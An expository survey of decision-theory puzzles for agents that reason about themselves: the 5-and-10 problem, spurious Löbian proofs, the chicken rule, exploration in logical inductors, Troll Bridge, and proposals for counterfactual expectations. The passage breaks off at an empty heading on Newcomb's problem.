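*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a simple version of the problem. An agent can take $5 or $10. It has its own source code and the code of its environment, which pays out whichever amount it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs about what each option yields. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, because 5 is less than 10.

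The problem arises because, in formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the agent takes the 5, the sentences "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the 10, it gets a million" are both true.

Write A for the agent's action and U for its utility, and let S be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves S. The agent, given enough time, finds the proof.
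2. According to S, the 5 yields 5 and the 10 yields 0, so the agent takes the 5.
3. The environment pays 5, which makes the first half of S true. The agent does not take the 10, which makes the second half true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. Peano arithmetic can itself carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves S.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the 5. Such a proof is called spurious, even though every line is valid. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

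*Embedded Agency* acknowledges that this agent is slightly rigged, since it takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what its actions yield and then take the better action. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the true consequences of its actions can be proved almost directly from the environment's code.

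But a spurious proof can be shorter than the true one. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev constructed a concrete agent that takes the bad option. UDT is updateless decision theory, which Slepnev modelled with proof-searching agents. He then considered adding a long computation to the branch of the environment that pays 10. A true proof has to work through that computation. The spurious proof doesn't have to, because the agent never reaches that branch, so it stays about as short as before. If the long branch pays 0 instead of 10, the agent may make the correct choice because of a spurious proof, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the agent understood its options.

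Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent that accepts anything worth at least 7 only has to prove that its chosen action meets this standard. It then takes that action, so the "if" condition in its proof is true. An agent that takes the 10 unless it can prove that the 5 is better must instead prove something about the 10 to reject it. Since it then doesn't take the 10, a spurious proof is enough.

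### The chicken rule

Slepnev had already published a remedy in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), using a rule he credits to Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that taking the 10 yields 0. It also proves, from the environment's code, that taking the 10 yields 10. Both can hold only if the agent does not take the 10, so Peano arithmetic would prove that too. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the 10, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, no such spurious proof exists. The rule prevents the proof by being in the agent's code, and the agent never has to act on it.

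The agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof of any length exists. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that have such an oracle and know the order in which they look for proofs. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities and stores the first one it can prove the action yields. If its list for the 5 begins with 5 and its list for the 10 begins with 0, it takes the 5. If both lists begin with the highest possible utility, it takes the 10.

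Starting the search from the highest utility has much the same effect as the chicken rule. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent avoids some action, it would also prove that this action yields the highest utility on the list, and the agent would have a reason to take it. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 essay, calls this an implicit exploration step. Benson-Tilsen proved that for his class of agents no other search order guarantees the best action in every environment.

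He was unhappy with this result because an agent that plays chicken seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also could not say whether such an agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code. Starting from the top also fails when the agent analyses another program. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment that gives 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Med", so it also proves that if the program did, it would receive 3. The search can therefore report "Med" as the program's best option.

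### One trader with most of the money

A logical inductor puts probabilities in place of proofs, so it might seem to escape the problem. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, argued that it doesn't. His agent faces the two bills every day, with utility U_n = A_n/10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. Its rule is

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

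This is LIEDT with ties broken in favor of the 10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor for which A_n settles on 5, so the result one would like to prove, that A_n settles on 10, does not hold for every logical inductor. He follows the standard construction of Garrabrant and colleagues, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. The trader spends all of it on conditional contracts that keep E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) near 0.5 and E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) near 0.

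The agent compares the two numbers and takes the 5. It receives 0.5, so the trader's bets about the 5 were accurate. Its bets about the 10 were absurd, but they are void. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. (Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process lists each day's result before the next day. If results arrive more slowly, the trader can use the trick on a sparser sequence of days.)

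In the toy market from before, let the rich trader have wealth 9 and be sure that taking the 10 yields nothing, and let an informed trader have wealth 1 and be sure that it yields 1. The price of a contract that pays 1 if U_n = 1, conditional on the agent taking the 10, is

(9 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.1.

So the agent expects 0.1 from taking the 10 and 0.5 from taking the 5. It takes the 5, which voids the contracts, so the informed trader never earns anything for being right. The traders still have 9 and 1, so the next day's price is 0.1 again.

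This agent's market correctly predicts that it will take the $5, so the agent passes the test of predicting its own action. There are no other agents to predict. The agent fails the test of consequences, but only for the action it does not take.

Calibration does not prevent this error, because every sentence in the market can have an accurate price. Suppose "A_n = 10" costs 2 cents and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" costs 0.2 cents, which gives the ratio of 0.1. Both sentences turn out false, so both low prices are good forecasts. The correct conditional expectation would require the joint sentence to cost 2 cents too, which is a worse forecast of a sentence that is false every day. As the probability that the agent takes the 5 rises, both prices can fall towards zero while their ratio stays at 0.1. The agent's choice depends on that ratio, which is never tested because the agent never takes the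 10.

### When the consequences have a proof

Oddly, the payoff of the 10 is easy to establish, since the definition of U_n is enough to prove that A_n = 10 implies U_n = 1. In a comment on Garrabrant's essay, Slepnev noted that proof-based agents with an oracle do not even need the chicken rule, and suggested that the obstacle lay in the approximation to such agents rather than in the ideal itself.

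Sam Eisenstat agreed, in a reply below Garrabrant's essay, that ideas about provability solve this instance. He would require each day's prices to follow the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and to give probability 1 to whatever has already been proved. Then "A_n = 10 → U_n = 1" has price 1. If "A_n = 10" has a price of 2 cents, "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" must have the same price, so the conditional expectation is 1. The rich trader cannot change this expectation, and the agent takes the 10 as long as the price of "A_n = 10" stays above zero.

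Eisenstat thought this left a harder problem unsolved, and he expected that problem to need new ideas. He saw the two bills as only an illustration of decisions in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. For example, if the payoff of the 10 depended on a very long computation, no proof would arrive in time to fix the conditional price, and the rich trader could set it as before.

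In 2018 Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, raised a different objection, that the construction fails even for the standard inductor, without Eisenstat's changes. The objection depends on how the standard algorithm limits each trader's stake. The algorithm scales down any order that could lose more than the trader's budget in some plausible world, so an order that cannot lose in any plausible world is never scaled down.

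At the same prices, 2 cents for "A_n = 10" and 0.2 cents for "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1", a small trader can sell a share of the former, buy a share of the latter, and keep 1.8 cents. Once the deductive process has listed "A_n = 10 → U_n = 1", the two shares are worth the same in every plausible world, so the trader cannot lose the 1.8 cents. The algorithm therefore does not reduce the order, whatever its size. The small trader can wait for the proof and then order as many shares as it can specify, a number that grows double-exponentially with the day. The rich trader on the other side could lose money if the agent took the 10, so its budget limits its orders. The small trader's orders far outweigh them, the conditional expectation rises to about 1, and the agent takes the 10.

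Appel concluded that the argument for different logical inductors settling on different bills is invalid as it stands. However, the loophole allows a proof about the result of an action to make the agent take that action, which is the kind of link Löb's theorem requires. If a spurious proof that taking the 10 yields 0 came first, a small trader could bet on that without limit, and the agent would take the 5. Appel strongly suspected, but did not prove, that a suitable order of proofs could steer any given logical inductor to either bill.

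So it is wrong to claim that a rich trader can keep an agent that uses the standard inductor taking the five dollars in this example. But the order of proofs may still lead to the same result for a different reason, and Appel's loophole doesn't work when no proof of the consequences arrives in time. It also doesn't work if the algorithm caps the size of every order, as in a modified inductor that Appel designed to get an agent across a bridge.

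Another commenter asked Eisenstat whether such a rich trader represented the real difficulty. He answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often assume an adversarial trader with enough wealth. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones, but called that a difficult question. Nobody in the exchange showed that an inductor with ordinary starting stakes would settle on the 5.

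### Traders that receive the action as an input

One possible repair is to stop using conditional probabilities. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a scheme that he attributes to Garrabrant, himself and possibly others. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Each trader receives a possible action as an input and returns a trading strategy for it. The algorithm runs a separate market for each action a, which gives a separate set of probabilities P_n[a] over possible worlds. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

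sum over worlds w of P_n[a](w) × U_n(w).

Each bill has its own market, one for input 5 and one for input 10. The estimate for the 10 does not involve dividing by the probability of taking it, so a tiny probability does not make the estimate undefined or fragile.

After the agent acts, the algorithm judges the traders only by their predictions for the action taken. Over time, the prices for the actions taken, P_n[a_n], form a logical inductor with respect to traders that can see those actions. The hope is that a trader that predicts well for the actions the agent takes will also predict well for those it doesn't take.

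Benson-Tilsen's scheme can still undervalue the option the agent never takes. Suppose one trader predicts that utility is the input divided by 10, and another predicts that utility is 0.5 if the input is 5, and 0 otherwise. If the agent takes the 5 every day, the two traders have identical records. Their starting wealth then determines which of them dominates the market for input 10, so if the second trader starts out much richer, it can keep the estimate for 10 too low. Benson-Tilsen wrote that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", and offered it as a natural baseline.

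### Taking the ten in order to learn

The agent never takes the 10, and uncertainty about the choice is no substitute for taking it. The commenter who questioned the rich trader also suggested adding wealthy traders who would keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader loses money only when the agent takes the 10, not when the market just gives that action some probability.

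*Embedded Agency* describes a related case, in which an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The probability of going right is above zero, so the expectation conditional on going right is well defined. But it describes a damaged agent, for which many other things are going wrong too. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

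Exploration, at some minimum rate ε, would supply the missing experience. The agent could roll dice to decide when to explore, as long as its market cannot tell in advance which days are exploration days. Otherwise the market could treat those days as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Garrabrant gets the unpredictability from the market itself. His exploring agent applies these rules in order:

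1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the 5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the 10.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, with ties going to the 10.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities. Benson-Tilsen had noticed in 2014 that a rule triggered only when an action's probability is exactly zero might leave the action with an infinitesimal probability, which a threshold above zero avoids.

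Suppose the rich trader has again made the 10 look worthless. The agent now takes the 10 only when the price of "A_n = 10" is below ε. So "A_n = 10" is true exactly when its own price is below ε, like the sentences of the contrarian agent. Its price approaches ε, and the agent takes the 10 on an irregular set of days that no efficient trader can predict. The contracts pay out on those days. In the toy market, the price of the contract rises from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.59 over four such days. Once the price is above 0.5, the agent starts to prefer the 10. If ε is 1%, this takes about 400 days.

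Garrabrant states that the exploring agent converges to taking the 10, except for a proportion ε of the time. More precisely, the *lower density* of taking the 5 is at most ε. This is the lowest level to which the share of days on which the agent takes the 5 keeps returning. The share may rise above ε in between, for the same reason that a calibrated forecaster's record can look poor at the end of a long block.

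A designer can also trigger exploration with a sentence that isn't about the agent's action. Let φ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when P_n(φ_n) < ε, and let the agent explore on the days when φ_n is true. The agent's own market can't reliably predict these days, but a stronger market may be able to. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* uses such sentences, with a threshold of one half, to compare two inductors. The second inductor's traders have enough time to compute the first one's prices, so they can work out which of the sentences are true. A predictor like the second inductor could therefore predict when the agent is about to explore.

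### What exploration costs

The agent gains knowledge by sometimes taking bad actions. Missing five dollars on one day in a hundred is a small loss, but the same rule can also make the agent take an action that would destroy it. If exploration gives it a 1% chance of taking that action on each of 100 days, it has only a 37% chance of never taking it. Garrabrant calls this the obvious problem with exploration, and it is worst for an agent that makes many different decisions.

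A smaller constant ε slows both the learning and the damage. If ε instead falls towards zero over time, the agent might stop learning about rare situations. *Density Zero Exploration*, a 2017 note on an idea of Garrabrant's, describes a schedule that avoids this. It assigns every efficiently computable set X of days a weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the kth day in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k.

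For example, let the set of all days have weight 1/2 and the set of days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have weight 1/4. On day one million, the first set alone would give a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of exploration. But day one million is the sixth day in the second set, so the probability is at least 1/24. For any infinite set X in the list, the sum p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) grows without bound, so the agent should keep exploring on those days forever, even though its overall rate of exploration approaches zero.

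*A difficulty with density zero exploration* pointed out in 2018 that this works less well with self-referential triggers when the agent learns only after a long delay whether it explored. The argument that exploration never stops uses a trader that bets against exploration every day and would get rich if it did stop. With slow feedback, the trader's possible debts grow without limit. If it bets cautiously to avoid this, it may earn too little from the falling prices to exploit the market. A later remark on the same page calls the objection correct but not very relevant, since it is enough for some infinite subset of the days to have good feedback.

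No such schedule removes the danger of a fatal action. An agent that never stops exploring will eventually take the action, even if its average exploration rate is close to zero. If it does stop, it may hold a wrong belief forever.

Garrabrant saw a larger problem, which is that the agent can now take the same action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it. The two cases can differ in running time and in how well others can predict the action. This makes no difference with the two bills, because a ten-dollar bill is worth the same either way. But another environment could reward an action when the agent takes it because it looks best and punish the same action when the agent is exploring.

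## Troll Bridge: a proof that a safe action is fatal

The chicken rule and exploration were meant to keep an agent from rejecting a good option because of a spurious proof. Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which both remedies work against the agent. Eisenstat found the result, and the standard exposition is *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019).

An agent wants to get to the other side of a river. It can take a bridge or settle for a worse route through the stream. Under the bridge lives a troll, who blows it up with the agent on it if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and otherwise does nothing. What counts as a dumb reason depends on the kind of agent. In the first version, it is having an inconsistent logic:

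- U = −10 if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent;
- U = +10 if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is consistent;
- U = 0 if the agent stays off the bridge.

Few mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it is, the troll never acts, and any agent that crosses the bridge gets 10. But an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can prove that crossing would kill it.

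### The agent that relies on proofs

The agent looks for proofs about what its actions yield, starting from the highest utility:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves "cross → U = 10", cross.
2. If it proves "stay → U = 10", stay.
3. If it proves "cross → U = 0", cross.
4. If it proves "stay → U = 0", stay.
5. Otherwise, stay.

Searching from the top is what protected this kind of agent from spurious proofs about the two bills. Let D, for disaster, be the sentence "cross → U = −10". The following argument uses nothing beyond Peano arithmetic:

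1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves D, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only under its first or third rule. So Peano arithmetic also proves that crossing yields 10, or that it yields 0.
3. Crossing cannot yield two different utilities. So Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross.
4. From "the agent does not cross" it follows that "cross → U = 10", because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists, and that the agent's first rule then makes it cross. So it also proves that the agent crosses, which makes it inconsistent.
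5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. So if Peano arithmetic proves D, then crossing does yield −10. In symbols, □D → D.
7. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves D.

The agent finds the proof of D and easily proves that staying yields 0. Unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, it finds no proof that crossing yields anything better, so it stays.

Demski's essay originally went straight from the two payoffs to the inconsistency, and a commenter supplied what is now step 4. In that step, the search order acts as a chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't cross makes it cross. Another commenter objected that the essay applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. In general this is a mistake, because "if A, then □B → B" does not give "if A, then B". The order above avoids the problem by applying Löb's theorem to D as a whole, which already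 contains the assumption of crossing as its "if" part.

Demski does not blame this agent for staying off the bridge. It acts only on what it can prove, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to what the agent believes about crossing. He thinks it should be unsure what would happen, but it is certain of an explosion. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

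One commenter suspected that the result depended on an arbitrary detail of the agent's code. If the fifth rule said "cross", step 2 would fail, because the agent might be crossing by default. Demski answered by changing the troll so that it blows up the bridge if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent *or* the agent crosses by default. Both reasons for crossing then lead to an explosion, and the proof works. This agent no longer seems to think that it controls arithmetic, but it still rejects the bridge because of a circular argument.

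The problem resembles the case of a gene that causes both a harmless habit and a disease, with an inconsistent logic in place of the gene. An inconsistent logic would both make the agent cross and cause the explosion, so crossing is evidence that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The proof-based agent refuses to cross, just as an evidential reasoner gives up the habit. Demski attributes the similarity to a shared method. Both reasoners add the action to what they know, as if they had observed it, and see what follows. He now considers Troll Bridge the better version of the gene problem.

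### An agent that could weigh the risk

An agent with probabilities should do better. It cannot be certain that its logic is sound, but it can judge that the odds are good and take the chance. Suppose it puts the probability of an explosion at one in a million. Crossing is then worth

10 × 0.999999 − 10 × 0.000001 = 9.99998,

and staying is worth 0.

The second version of the problem gives the agent probabilities P that respect logic, so that anything provable has probability 1 and anything refutable has probability 0. Its rules are:

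1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if there is a tie.

The first two rules are the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first one.

Suppose again that D is provable and that the agent crosses. Since D has probability 1, the expectation conditional on crossing is −10 wherever it is defined, and the expectation conditional on staying is 0. Crossing therefore did not look better than staying, so the agent must have crossed because P(cross) = 0, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. This proves □D → D, so D is provable by Löb's theorem.

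If the logic is sound, the chicken rule again never triggers. As long as P gives some probability to everything the logic does not disprove, the expectation conditional on crossing is well defined and equals −10, so the agent stays.

The agent can keep its one-in-a-million estimate as long as it gives crossing a probability of at most one in a million, so that it expects to cross only if its logic has failed. The overall chance of an explosion is then tiny, but the chance of an explosion given that the agent crosses is 1. As with the two bills, the agent's forecasts of what will happen are fine, and the problem is in the ratio that determines its choice.

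The size of the loss makes no difference. Demski points out that the agent would refuse a bridge worth 10 even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion. An agent that weighed the risk would refuse at those stakes only if it thought an explosion more than 99.99999% likely. But the proof never uses the number 10, and it uses the loss only to establish that a destroyed bridge is worse than staying. If the explosion left the agent with +1, the proof would fail. An agent that had proved "cross → U = 1" would cross because 1 is more than 0, and the troll would have no reason to act.

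The agent makes what looks like a plain mistake. Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because the troll can also punish crossing on a tie. Deleting the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was there to prevent, which Demski thinks are much more common. He calls this a catch-22. Troll Bridge was first invented as a counterexample to a proposed replacement that generalises the chicken rule by using the lengths of proofs to judge the consequences of actions.

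### Crossing safely for a long time, then stopping

The agent may not be able to learn that the bridge is safe by crossing it as an experiment. It would be crossing to explore, not because crossing is a good idea, and the troll may count that as dumb. *Troll Bridge* connects exploration to dumb crossing through a series of rules, each slightly different from the one before. An agent can take an action when it proves that it won't, when the action has probability 0, when the action has probability below ε, or at random with probability ε. The last rule is ordinary exploration.

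The third version therefore has an agent that occasionally explores by flipping a coin, and otherwise follows the second agent's rules, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose it is provable that crossing on a certain day yields −10. The agent then knows that staying is better that day, so if it crosses, either it is exploring or P(cross) is 0 because Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The bridge blows up in both cases, so crossing does yield −10. This proves that if crossing provably yields −10, then it does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem it follows that crossing provably yields −10.

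Demski claims that LIEDT with exploration might cross successfully for a long time, collecting its 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

The safe crossings don't refute the proof, because each day has its own sentence D_n. On an early day when the agent crosses and gets 10, D_n is false, so no sound logic proves it. The step from "D_n is provable" to "D_n is true" requires the market to have reacted to the proof by the time the agent chooses on day n. The step can therefore hold only from some late day on, and whether it does depends on how the market treats a proof of D_n.

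Demski left out the proof of this claim, which he described as a little more complicated than the others, and told a commenter that he would try to add it. Nobody appears to have published it in full. The closest substitute is an analysis by Appel, who had found the argument rather sketchy. Appel concluded that an agent probably does end up refusing the bridge if its market moves a sentence to probability 1 as soon as a proof appears. The standard inductor doesn't do that, but Appel found a loophole in its rich-trader construction that lets a small trader bet without limit on a sentence once it has been proved. In Appel's view, this appears to allow the same failure. The claim about LIEDT is therefore best treated as a well-motivated conjecture.

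An agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning can also fail at the bridge, depending on what it believes at the start. If it expects the worst, it crosses only when exploring, the troll blows up the bridge every time, and its low opinion of crossing is confirmed. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses even when it isn't exploring, and it keeps crossing. The agents that reason about proofs end up refusing to cross whatever they believed before they found their argument.

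### Is the agent wrong to stay?

Some objections concern whether the proof applies to any agent that could exist. The probabilistic version assumes that the agent respects every theorem of Peano arithmetic, including theorems it has not yet found. One commenter argued that if □ means "provable", a limited agent may not know of the proof and may cross for good reasons, but that if □ means "found by the agent's search", Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the search covers only finitely many theorems.

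Demski chose the second meaning and replied that a limited theorem prover can still carry out a version of Löb's argument about itself. The discussion also cites Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. But Demski granted that this takes extra assumptions, because a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof. Another commenter proposed an agent whose rule of thumb gives crossing a 99% chance of success. Such an agent crosses until it sees the proof. Demski said the rule of thumb doesn't help after that, because an agent that is uncertain about logic still accepts a proof once it has seen one.

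The computer scientist Paul Christiano doubted that the argument holds for logical inductors in particular. In the comments on one of Demski's earlier proposals, he wrote that one has to be very careful about Löb's theorem and about what counts as "sufficiently large". He suggested asking what happens when a trader that starts with 90% of the wealth trades heavily to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 on a proof, this trader loses its influence as soon as the proof appears. If the inductor instead comes to believe proofs quickly but not immediately, he would be surprised if the result were much different, though he could see how the distinction might block the argument. Appel's work on Christiano's question showed that it was a good one.

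Other readers accepted the proof and thought the agent was right. One summarized the agent's reasoning this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved my own consistency, which means I am inconsistent, and so the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that the summary was fair, but he found the reasoning neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane.

Demski compared the problem to chess. A player sees that she can checkmate in four moves if she exposes her queen. She then reasons that only poor players expose their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. She has treated the move as evidence against her own skill before working out whether it was good. His opponent in the discussion replied that if a player's skill varies from day to day, a dumb-looking move *is* evidence that she will play badly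 today, and she should allow for it. Demski conceded this, but maintained that the inference is circular if the only thing wrong with the move is the blunders it is supposed to predict. He also decided that the probabilistic agent supported his argument better, because an agent that can take calculated risks has no prior reason to think it would cross the bridge only by mistake, while an agent that acts only on proofs has some.

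Another commenter separated the agent's point of view from an observer's. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. The agent, while still deciding, should consider only what crossing would bring about. This is essentially the causal theorist's answer to the gene problem. It seems right for the bridge, but it doesn't explain how a program can work out what its action would bring about when the connection is mathematical rather than physical.

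One commenter suggested that the agent could avoid the argument if it had an option to stop a line of thought that looks dangerous, or to roll its beliefs back to an earlier state. Demski objected that the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when a logical inductor's beliefs are still poor, including its beliefs about which thoughts are dangerous. If it wrongly decides to avoid a useful line of reasoning, it has no way to correct the error.

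### A market that can ignore a proof

Appel's solution changes the inductor but not the agent's decision rule. In this version of the problem, a successful crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5, and an attempt to cross while exploring ends in an explosion worth 0. The modified algorithm limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell in a day, according to its budget. If a trader with $1 finds a proof that crossing is fatal, it can trade only about as many shares as $1 allows, and a trader with $1,000 on the other side can absorb the order.

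This breaks the Löbian argument, which needs the step "if there is a proof of disaster, the agent will not cross, except to explore". With limited orders, the agent may see such a proof and cross anyway, and the bridge would then hold. The step is therefore false, so a sound logic cannot prove that crossing leads to disaster.

Appel still has to make the agent cross, and does so with the kind of trader Christiano had in mind, an "enforcer" that starts with a great deal of money. From a certain day on, it buys shares in a successful crossing, conditional on an attempt, whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and it is ready to spend its whole budget by the time the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, the conditional expectation of crossing stays at 0.505 or more. The agent therefore crosses, since staying is worth only 0.5.

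The other traders can sell to the enforcer for as long as they like, but they lose by it. If one crossing in a hundred is an exploration, each share bought at 51 cents earns the enforcer on average

0.99 × $0.49 − 0.01 × $0.51 = $0.48.

Gamblers who keep making losing bets against a much richer opponent are very unlikely ever to catch up. So a designer who gives the enforcer enough money at the start should be able to make it as close to certain as they like that the agent will cross forever, except on some of its exploration days. The argument requires a theorem about gamblers that Appel was extremely confident of but didn't prove. It also assumes that news of explosions reaches the market no faster than news of safe crossings.

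The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that bets ever larger sums on already proved sentences can exploit the small gap between their prices and 1. Appel argues that every theorem in the original paper still holds, since the traders in those proofs need only modest orders. A more serious weakness is that the good outcome depends on which traders are rich at the start. If an equally rich trader bets on disaster and keeps the conditional expectation below 0.5, the agent attempts the bridge only when exploring, the troll blows it up each time, and that trader makes money.

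Appel called the construction a hack and expected a true solution to use no exploration steps. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) objects more generally to solutions that let an agent reason logically but somewhat loosely. Tightening the link between proofs and prices improves the agent's beliefs by every ordinary standard, since it stops traders from making risk-free profits. It would be odd if better beliefs led to much worse decisions, and even odder to keep the link loose for that reason alone.

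### Pricing counterfactuals separately

Demski's own proposal is to let the market's probabilities reflect every proof, but to stop basing the agent's choices on the conditional probabilities. The agent would instead use a second set of numbers, its counterfactual expectations of what would happen if it took each action. Causal decision theory also uses two such sets, but Demski, unusually, wants them to agree.

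His reason is a claim that he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Suppose, for example, that an agent's conditional expectation for an action is 4 but its counterfactual expectation is 6. Before it chooses, a bookmaker offers it 4.50 for a contract that makes it hand over whatever utility the action yields. The contract is void if the agent does something else. The agent accepts because, going by its conditional expectation, it would hand over only 4. When it is time to choose, the bookmaker offers to cancel the contract for 5.50 if the agent takes the action. The agent now goes by its counterfactual expectation and expects to hand over 6 if it keeps the contract, so it accepts again. It loses 1 overall if it takes the action, whatever the action yields, and gains nothing if it doesn't.

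This seems to favour evidential decision theory, which uses conditional expectations throughout but gets Troll Bridge wrong. Eisenstat had originally presented the problem as an argument for causal decision theory. In his view, an agent's counterfactuals are largely up to the agent, much as a Bayesian's starting probabilities are, and need to meet only a few coherence conditions. One such condition, given by Demski, is that C(A|B) and B together imply A, where C(A|B) means "if B happened, A would happen". Counterfactuals about the action the agent takes must therefore come true, so the agent can test a counterfactual by acting on it. Demski reports that Eisenstat eventually accepted the betting argument as well.

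The two positions are compatible if counterfactual and conditional expectations are equal in fact but not by definition. Suppose an agent expects 10 from crossing by both measures. In the Löbian argument, if D were provable, the conditional expectation would drop to −10. But the agent chooses by its counterfactual expectation, which need not drop too. So it may still cross because crossing looks good, which is not a dumb reason, and the bridge would hold. The provability of D therefore no longer implies D, and Löb's theorem does not apply. Since no proof of D turns up, the conditional expectation stays at 10 as well. The two expectations differ only under a supposition that never comes true, so a bookmaker can't profit from the difference.

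The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two numbers differ. Demski answers that it would then punish every agent that does not decide evidentially, and evidential agents don't cross. No agent could get across, so refusing would no longer be a mistake.

Getting the two sets of numbers to agree in practice is harder. Demski's example is a simple form of Newcomb's problem. A small box holds $1, and a big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. One trader assumes that the contents are fixed whatever the agent does. If p is the probability that the agent takes only the big box, this trader values one-boxing at 10p and two-boxing at 1 + 10p. A second trader assumes that the predictor is always right, so it values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1.

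Suppose p is one half and the first trader dominates the market, so the prices are 5 and 6. The second trader buys one share in one-boxing and sells one in two-boxing. The agent takes one box and receives $10, so the first share rises from 5 to 10 and the second trader gains 5. But the dominant trader now concludes that the big box was full and that two-boxing would have paid 11, so the second share rises from 6 to 11 and the second trader loses 5. It makes no profit, even though its predictions for the action taken are always right, because the market never gets evidence of what the other action would have paid. If these had been conditional contracts, the one on two-boxing would have been void and the trader would have kept its 5.

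Demski therefore considers a new kind of conditional contract. Like the old kind, it would be void if the agent doesn't take the action, but traders could not assemble it out of ordinary shares, so a proof of D would not automatically fix its price. A trader who bet on disaster because of the proof would collect only if the agent actually crossed and the bridge blew up. This approach abandons the ratio formula for conditional probability even where the formula works well, which he admits is a radical step. In the discussion he granted that one version of the contract sounded like a huge hack. He has not constructed a complete theory, and he says the problem is mostly settled provided the mathematics works out.

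One of Demski's critics found the Dutch book argument less than decisive because it treats the bettor as standing outside the world in which the agent acts. Demski replied that his case did not rest entirely on that argument. He thought it a point in his favour that ordinary probabilistic reasoning could achieve so much without giving up more assumptions.

The same critic asked how the agent should form its counterfactual expectations. Being sure that crossing yields 10 is not a method, because another agent could be just as sure that crossing yields −10, never cross, and never be proved wrong. Demski answers that an agent whose two sets of expectations disagree has a reason to experiment, because the result is worth knowing. Provided it doesn't fear a trap, it will cross often enough to bring the two sets into agreement.

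But suppose the agent does have a method, and it amounts to reasoning in some logic X. The critic argued that the troll can then blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent, and the same proof works with X in place of Peano arithmetic. Demski replied that X can be too weak for Löb's theorem, and that he intends it to be, but he still called the worry serious. A system with no built-in logic may learn one from experience, and if it comes to trust something like Peano arithmetic strongly enough, the same argument will apply to it. He thought the wrong starting distribution of wealth among the traders could have this effect even in his own proposal, which allows a rational agent either to cross or to refuse.

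## Newcomb's problem and blackmail letters

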